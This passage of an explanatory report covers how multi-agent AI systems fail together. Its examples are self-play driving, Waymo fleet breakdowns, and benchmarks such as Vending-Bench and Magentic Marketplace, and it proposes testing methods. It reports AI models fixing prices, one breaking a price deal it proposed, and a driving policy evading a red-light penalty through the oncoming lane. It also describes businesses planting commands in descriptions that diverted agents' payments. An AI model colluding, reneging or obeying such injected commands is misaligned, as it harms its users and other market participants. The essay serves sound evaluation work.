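| CARLA: routes with hand-designed hazards | 94.7 | 88.3 |
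| nuPlan: other cars react | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax: scenes recorded by Waymo | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The Waymax figures use a formula the researchers devised themselves. In that test, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers reviewed them and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. Most of the rest happened because a rule-driven car swerved into the policy's car or because the scene began with a collision.

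In a simulation where every driver was a copy of the network set to drive safely, each drove over 3 million kilometres on average between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police. The comparison favours the network, because all the other drivers were also set to drive safely and the simulator gave it the positions of nearby vehicles.

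Real people also played a smaller part in the tests than the paper's phrase "amidst recorded human drivers" suggests. In nuPlan and Waymax, the starting positions came from real traffic, but versions of IDM controlled the other cars' acceleration and braking. None of the three tests shows how people would respond to the policy. *TerraZero* (2026), which presents a later simulator, notes that Gigaflow's training maps were all synthetic, though the policy performed well on real maps in two of the tests.

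Self-play succeeded in traffic, although in Diplomacy it produced an agent, DORA, that did poorly among players with human habits. One likely reason for the difference is that Apple's rewards already include many human conventions, such as keeping to a lane and stopping at red lights. Training with such varied drivers probably also made it harder for the copies to develop conventions that only they shared.

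### What happens with fewer rules

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, removed most of those rules. Their drivers gained a point for reaching a goal and lost one for colliding or leaving the road. After training only by self-play, the drivers caused collisions in 2.1% of test scenes in which all other road users followed recorded human paths.

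The researchers then added a penalty for differing from a policy that imitates people, much as Diplodocus's developers did in Diplomacy. The imitation policy learned from only 30 minutes of recorded driving, yet the rate of at-fault collisions fell to 0.7%. A model that relied mainly on imitation and was trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes.

However, cars trained with the 30 minutes of human data also left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%. They completed 96.8% of scenes without colliding or leaving the road, almost the same as the 96.7% without human data. With 30 hours of human data, this rose to 97.6%. The test may also favour human-like driving, because the recorded drivers left room for the original car and can't make room for one that behaves differently.

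A team at the University of Tartu in Estonia tried to build on Apple's approach, aiming eventually to drive in their city. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that their better network scored 29 on a set of CARLA routes where Apple's had scored 93. The Tartu network was about a tenth the size of Apple's and had trained on 57 years of driving instead of 9,500, so this isn't a fair test of self-play, but the network's mistakes are still informative.

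- When it pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, both sometimes braked in time and then stayed there, because neither did anything to resolve the standoff.
- In 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, two copies of the network never collided. But in 59% of them, the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines changed who yielded in only one case.
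- It sometimes avoided the penalty for crossing a red light's stop line by driving around the line in the oncoming lane.

The side-road result shows that good self-play results can hide a problem. The copies coordinated perfectly, but mostly by a convention that ignored the road markings, whereas a human driver on the main road would expect priority. The researchers had not rewarded the network for yielding at stop lines, partly because they found yielding hard to define precisely enough.

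Other recent results on self-play are mixed. *DriveZero* (2026) compared training a single car among recorded and rule-driven traffic with self-play, in which the same policy also controlled up to ten of the surrounding cars. Self-play gave no consistent advantage across six closed-loop tests. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extended self-play to cars that drive from camera images and achieved the best score so far on HUGSIM, another closed-loop benchmark, but its training simulator can't represent debris, unusual obstacles or weather.

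### A free road that slows everyone down

Drivers also affect one another through their choice of route, and even perfect forecasts may not help with this. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described the best-known example in 1968.

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, either through A or through B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and take T/100 minutes when T drivers use them. The roads from Start to B and from A to End are wide and always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes

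2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time at all. A driver who uses both narrow roads and the link would need only about 40 minutes if everyone else stayed put, so drivers start to switch. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes even with all 4,000 drivers on it, which still beats 45, so everyone ends up using both. Each trip then takes

4,000/100 + 0 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes.

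No driver can save time by switching alone, because either old route would take 85 minutes. Together, the drivers lose 1,000 hours per trip. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each driver's best choice is the same whatever the others do, so better forecasts of the others' choices wouldn't change anything.

A coordinator that controlled every car could use the link to cut the average trip slightly, to 64.7 minutes. The best plan sends 500 drivers across it and splits the rest evenly between the old routes. But the 500 would take 45 minutes and the other 3,500 would take 67.5, so each of the 3,500 would have a reason to ignore the instructions.

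### When an app sends everyone the same way

Navigation apps can cause a different problem, even without a new road. Suppose the link is closed again, and an app sends all its users through A because that route was slightly faster a few minutes ago. Drivers without the app split evenly.

| Share of drivers using the app (%) | Minutes through A | Minutes through B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67 | 63 |
| 50 | 75 | 55 |
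| 100 | 85 | 45 |

If the app then detects that B is faster and sends all its users there, the jam moves to B. A small app could do this without much harm, but a popular one makes its own forecasts wrong, as happens with a shared attendance forecast at El Farol. The popular app could avoid this by spreading its users across both routes.

Navigation apps can send enough drivers down the same small roads to annoy the people who live there. In January 2018, Leonia, a New Jersey town near the George Washington Bridge, closed about 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour because apps were directing commuters through them. This example doesn't show whether the commuters' trips became slower overall.

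### Seven thousand dark signals

Cars that run the same software can react in the same way even when nobody coordinates their routes. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark across the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

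The cars had a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the cars would occasionally request confirmation that they were making the safest choice. During the power cut, they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

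A team that answers cars' requests for help can quickly fall behind. Suppose it can answer 40 requests a minute. It keeps up when 30 arrive each minute, but at 50 the backlog grows by ten a minute, and after an hour a car that asks for help must wait 15 minutes. Each request may be sensible, but a team large enough for scattered problems can be far too small when every car has the same problem at once.

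Waymo attributes most of the gridlock to the outage itself, though its account omits how many cars stopped and for how long. On the day, the company told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to its depots in waves so they didn't all set off together. Afterwards, it gave the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

Stationary robotaxis can also trap one another. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, pointed out that some were blocking others during the power cut. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if remote operators handle each car separately.

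### More stranded fleets in 2026

In 2026, heavy traffic after San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks trapped dozens of Waymo cars near the Presidio, a large park, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of power and needed towing. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that cars without charge blocked traffic. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several Waymo cars caused jams in November when they couldn't get through flooded streets during a storm. The company temporarily paused its San Francisco service.

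These events are weaker evidence of correlated errors than the power cut, because the July traffic jam would have delayed any car and a flooded street can stop human drivers too. But each event disabled several cars in the same area at about the same time, so a fleet's average breakdown rate would be a poor guide to the risk of such a cluster. Waymo is also likely to meet more of these events as it grows. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo was operating in 15 US cities and that its cars kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for.

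Later in November, Waymo recalled its robotaxis because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where people direct traffic. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that California had already banned them from its freeways after a series of incidents, including one when a car tried to pass a rolling police roadblock. The recall is a software update, so Waymo can correct the fault across the fleet without taking the cars off the road.

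## How should an agent be tested before it acts among many others?

A developer could test a single robotaxi for years without discovering the backlog that formed in San Francisco, because one car can't overload the team that answers its requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out more generally that agents that are safe individually may still fail together. It recommends assembling all the agents as they will be deployed and letting them interact in a sandbox over many rounds, because such failures take time to develop.

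### What present tests cover

AI companies usually publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. The multi-agent section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers what the card calls orchestration, in which several agents work on the same task. No heading in the card refers to a test among actors with separate goals, though a section with a broader heading could include one.

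According to the summary page *Andon Labs*, the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a multi-agent test, Vending-Bench Arena. In the solo version, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. In the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 led the solo ranking with an average final balance of $11,182 over five runs. In an Arena round in July 2026, it came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. One round isn't enough to show which model competes better, but it revealed behavior that a solo test can't reveal. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began coordinating their prices, and that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

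Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

Other tests vary in how the actors move and who the tested agent meets:

| Test | Timing | The other actors |
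|---|---|---|
| Language models in Vernon Smith's auction | One at a time, in random order | Copies of the same model |
| DPBench (dining philosophers) | In turns or all at once | Copies of the same model |
| GT-HarmBench | All at once, for one round | Copies in the main results, other models in an appendix |
| Diplomacy benchmark by Duffy and colleagues | All at once, over many rounds | Six copies of one fixed model |
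| Cattle Trade | All at once within each bidding round | Other models and simple programs |
| nuPlan (driving) | Continuous | Recorded or rule-driven cars |
| Magentic Marketplace | At any moment | AI customers and businesses |

Few of these tests put an agent among unfamiliar actors that adapt to it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, also finds that evaluations mostly cover fixed, closed systems and often don't isolate the effect of interaction. It counts six evaluations that compare a multi-agent system with a matched run under a single principal (the party an agent acts for). Without that comparison, a tester can't tell whether an agent failed because of the other actors or would have failed anyway.

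Ren and colleagues found in November 2026 that no study they reviewed had applied market-level measures of herding to live trading by AI agents. The evidence on herding by these agents therefore comes almost entirely from simulations.

### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, AI agents shop for customers and sell for businesses. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, ran it with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives proposals and pays. An order that lacks anything on the list is worthless, so

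customer's gain = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. A customer who wants food that costs $20 on average therefore gains $20 from a suitable order at that price, but loses $20 if the restaurant turns out to have no outdoor seating.

When the software gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers, but they did worse when they had to search for themselves. Lengthening the list of results from three to 100 also reduced customers' total gain with other models, by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

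Agents also chose the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market it was only 4.5-fold. In a companion test of whether agents favour the first business in a list, the three businesses were identical. If the proposals in the response-order test were also identical, the customer lost nothing by taking the first one, and the result shows only that agents didn't wait to compare.

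The marketplace has many actors, but customers barely compete with each other. The business records list menus, prices and amenities but not stock or the number of tables, so one customer's order doesn't seem to leave less for anyone else. The agents also don't learn from earlier trades. A harder test would give each restaurant four tables and have 100 agents book dinner for seven o'clock.

### GT-HarmBench

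Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested one round of hidden choices between two players. Their benchmark contains 1,535 stories about high-stakes decisions, such as whether two rival states should limit autonomous weapons. GPT-5.1 wrote the stories from a public catalogue of AI risks, fitting each to one of six simple games. Across 15 models, the players reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of cases:

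| Game | Best joint outcome (%) |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47 |
| Battle of the sexes (both want to match but prefer different options) | 47 |
| Stag hunt (cooperation pays most but is risky alone) | 57 |
| Chicken (the worst outcome comes if neither gives way) | 77 |
| Coordination (both simply want to match) | 80 |
| No conflict | 100 |

The score partly measures willingness to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish model could forecast its opponent perfectly and still score zero. The battle of the sexes game is a better test of whether models can anticipate each other.

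The main results come from pairing each model with a copy of itself. Mixed pairs scored six points lower on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss. Shuffling the options in the coordination game also lowered success, by 10.5 points on average. Many models had been matching by picking whichever option came first, which fails if the other actor has a different list.

Cobben and colleagues also tested remedies on six models by adding them to the stories. A trusted mediator who recommended an action to each player raised the share of best outcomes from 62% to about 93%. But in Chicken, contracts and messages led to more crashes. Models often went straight when they learned that the other side would swerve, and crashes rose from 6% of cases to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages. A developer should therefore test a coordination mechanism together with the agents that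 will use it.

### A test programme

The failures in games, markets and traffic suggest eight tests:

| Test | Failure it catches | Measure | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task in turns and at once | Dependence on seeing others' moves | Difference in failure rates | Few failures in turns, many at once |
| Forecasts with others' actions shown and hidden | Poor prediction of others | Accuracy of stated probabilities | With actions hidden, no better than a simple rule |
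| Predicted against realised success | Overconfident planning | Predicted minus actual success rate | A large gap that grows with the number of options |
| One agent among strangers, and copies around one stranger | Conventions that only copies share | Score compared with an equal share | Copies dominate, but a lone agent does badly |
| Held-out populations | Tuning to familiar actors | Average and worst scores | A sharp drop among new actors |
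| Trained exploiter | Predictable weaknesses | The exploiter's winnings | It wins far more than ordinary rivals do |
| Rising share of similar agents | Crowding and sudden rushes | Cost to the whole group at each share | Costs rise steeply with the share |
| Errors compared between models | Shared mistakes | Correlation and rate of joint failures | Models fail together far more often than chance predicts |

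### Testing timing, forecasts and plans

The order of turns can affect the results of the turn-based version of a task. *Position* (2026) reports that reordering the agents in a sequential system changed one small Llama model's approval rate by up to 59 percentage points. Five agents can take turns in 120 orders, so the tester should sample many of them and report the spread of results. Both versions should also allow each agent the same number of actions.

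If an agent fails only when everyone moves at once, as GPT-5.2 did in Hasan and BusiReddyGari's five-philosopher test, the cause is probably that it can't see the others' choices. If it also fails when agents take turns, the tester should check the instructions and the task first.

To test forecasting, Ni and colleagues hid the other players' Diplomacy orders and scored guesses at the whole board. For odds on single moves, a tester can use the Brier score:

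Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)².

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose an agent repeatedly puts the chance that a Russian army will leave at 80%. If the army leaves 80% of the time, the agent scores 0.16. If it leaves only half the time, the agent scores 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%.

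In the planning test, the agent should state each plan's chance of success before it acts. With 500 plans, the standard error of the measured success rate is about two percentage points, so the test would easily detect an overstatement as large as the 40 points Ni and colleagues found. The tester should repeat the test with one, three and ten candidate plans. If the predicted success rate rises with the number of candidates but the actual rate doesn't, the agent is choosing the plans it overrates most.

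### Testing against strangers and opponents

DORA easily beat SearchBot when it played alongside copies of itself but did badly alone among SearchBots, so an agent should be tested both alone and in a group. Testing two, three or four copies among unfamiliar agents would also show how many copies must be present for the agent's conventions to work. The unfamiliar agents should include a version of the same agent from a separate training run.

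DeepMind's Melting Pot, a 2021 benchmark, made held-out populations a standard part of testing in multi-agent reinforcement learning. Developers trained their agents together, and the benchmark then placed some of them among unfamiliar agents. An expanded version followed in 2022, and a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference applied the idea to language models in a simulator called Concordia.

Today's agents should be tested among models from several companies. *Emergence World* (2026) argues that a model certified as safe in isolation may behave unsafely alongside models from other companies. Once developers tune their agent to the results from a test population, that population no longer shows how the agent handles unfamiliar actors, so an outside tester should withhold some actors from the developers.

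The tester freezes the agent and trains a new opponent, called an exploiter, solely to beat it, as DORA's developers did. The tester should also train a second exploiter against a reference agent, using the same amount of computing, to see whether the tested agent is unusually weak. An exploiter's failure to beat the agent is only modestly reassuring, because a better one might succeed.

Text may be the easiest way to exploit a language model. In Magentic Marketplace, Bansal and colleagues had businesses put invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors or commands for the model in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but the commands often diverted all payments made by GPT-4o and two smaller models. These attacks were fixed in advance, so a rival who rewrites the text after each failure would be a harder test.

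### Testing crowds and shared errors

Ross and colleagues raised the share of language-model traders in their misinformation experiment from zero to 100% in steps of 20 points. The effect of raising it depended on what the agents read, so a tester should run the series once with accurate shared information and again with misleading information. Small steps matter near a threshold, as in Wang and Saxena's simulation, where a crash was rare with 100 agents but likely with 200.

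To compare models' errors, the tester gives the models the same scenarios and removes the part of each answer that the known facts explain. Ross and colleagues fitted this part on one set of scenarios and measured the errors on another. If two models' errors have a correlation of 0.48 over 64 scenarios, the true correlation could plausibly range from 0.27 to 0.65. A margin of about 0.1 either way would require roughly 230 scenarios.

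When each test result is a pass or a fail, the tester can compare how often two models fail together with how often they would if their errors were independent. Two models that each fail 5% of the time should, if independent, fail together in 0.25% of cases. If they fail together in 3%, switching from one to the other provides much less protection than a tester would expect from their separate scores.

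### How many games are enough?

Results in many-player games vary enormously. SearchBot's average score in 116 seven-player games had a standard error of 3.2 points. The standard error is the spread of single-game scores divided by the square root of the number of games, so

spread = 3.2 × √116 ≈ 34.5 points per game.

To reduce the standard error to one point, a tester would need

(34.5 ÷ 1)² ≈ 1,190 games.

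Comparing two agents takes even more games. If one agent is really four points better and scores vary this much, a tester needs about 1,170 games with each agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Each agent played 50 games in the tournament with Diplodocus.

Testers can run fewer games by pairing them, so that each agent plays the same country from the same starting positions against the same opponents. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, half as many games are enough. Filling more seats with copies of the tested agent helps much less, because the seven scores in a game always add up to 100% and so aren't independent.

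Detecting rare failures and comparing failure rates both require many test episodes. GPT-5.2 had no deadlocks in 20 turn-based episodes with five philosophers, but an agent that deadlocked 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting the same result. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 episodes without a failure. When everyone moved at once, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of episodes and random play in 13.3%. Reliably telling those two rates apart would take about 175 episodes of each.

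Even a large sample covers only the conditions in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. For example, three hundred episodes with no observed failures among copies of an agent would provide little evidence of how it behaves among unfamiliar actors.

### Is this practical?

Developers can limit the computation that testing requires by starting with one-round games and tests against simple programs, and saving long simulations for agents that pass. A single Vending-Bench run uses 60 to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), according to TechFeed, so a thousand runs could use 100 billion. One-round games such as those in GT-HarmBench need far fewer. No player reacts to another, so a tester can record each model's choices once and combine them afterwards. For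 15 models, choices in both roles cover all 225 ordered pairings. An agent that books one person's meetings also needs less testing than one that manages savings for a million people.

Developers can't know which actors their agent will meet, but they can test candidate agents in several plausible mixtures and see whether their choice of agent changes. Suppose agent X scores 20% among cautious actors and 8% among aggressive ones, while agent Y scores 15% and 13%. If scores vary in proportion to the mixture, X is better on average only when more than half the actors are cautious. A developer who can't tell which group will be larger might reasonably choose Y, because its worst score is 13% rather than 8%.

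Simulated people are a more serious weakness, because language models can be more alike than people are, and real people may treat an agent differently once they recognize it as an AI. A tester can first check whether the simulation reproduces known human results, such as the prices in Vernon Smith's auction, and then run smaller trials with real people. Using different model families for the tested agent, the simulated people and the judge also helps. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* warns that when evaluators come from the same family as the tested model, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Until a simulation has matched human behavior in the relevant setting, testers should investigate failures but not release an agent just because it passed.

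Some developers may argue that system-wide effects are a regulator's responsibility. They would be partly right, because only somebody who can see all the agents can detect some of these effects. Ren and colleagues point out that no single firm's records can show whether agents across a market are herding. They also describe credit simulations in which every agent passed its own fairness check, yet the agents together disadvantaged one group.

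However, a firm can test what happens when its own agents all react at once, as Waymo's cars did in the power cut. EU rules already require investment firms to test trading algorithms before deployment and monitor them in real time. Regulators could test different firms' agents together, but the firms would have to supply working versions and keep them up to date.

### Release in stages

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some problems appear only in real use. Developers should therefore release an agent gradually. It can begin by recommending actions without taking them. This tests its forecasts on current events, but as in a backtest, nobody reacts to the agent. The agent can then act with a few users and under strict limits, which ordinary software should enforce.

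A small pilot can badly understate the harm from a full release. In the earlier road example, a navigation app that sends all its users the same way delays each user by two minutes when 10% of drivers use it, but by 20 minutes when everyone does.

A developer can test the agent in a small, separate area, such as one town, where a large share of people use it, and compare the results with similar towns that don't. Comparing users with non-users in the same town could mislead, because the users' choices change the traffic for everyone. Where no separate area exists, as in a global market, the developer has to rely more on simulation and expand the agent's use slowly.

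After release, the developer should monitor the group as well as each agent. For a robotaxi fleet, useful measures include how many cars stop in the same area at once and how quickly staff clear requests for help. A monthly average can hide many breakdowns on one day, because a fleet with ten breakdowns every day has the same average as one with 300 on a single day and none on the other 29. If breakdowns are independent and fairly rare for each car, the variance of the daily count should be close to its mean. In the second fleet, the variance is about 290 times the mean.

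For trading, one established measure of herding is named after the economists Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny. In a common form, it is

H = |p − p̄| − A.

Here p is the share of active traders in one stock who are buying, p̄ is the average share of buyers across all stocks, and A is the gap that chance alone would produce. If 80 of 100 agents trading a stock buy it when p̄ is 0.50, the gap is 0.30. Chance explains about 0.04 of that, so H, the gap beyond chance, is 0.26. The agents traded alike, but they may all have responded correctly to good news. A reviewer should also check whether the price soon reversed and whether the agents had relied on the same source. An exchange or regulator would need to pool records from many firms to run these checks on a whole market.

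The developer should decide before release which results will lead it to slow, limit or stop the agents, and should repeat the key tests whenever the model changes. Ren and colleagues note that vendors update the models they host, so the version in use may not be the one a firm approved. One update can change thousands of agents on the same day, so updates should be released in stages too.

Finally, investigators need detailed records from before a failure, including what each agent saw, which model version it ran and when it acted. Even with records, finding the cause is hard. On one benchmark that Ren and colleagues cite, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failed multi-agent runs, but the decisive step in only 14.2%.
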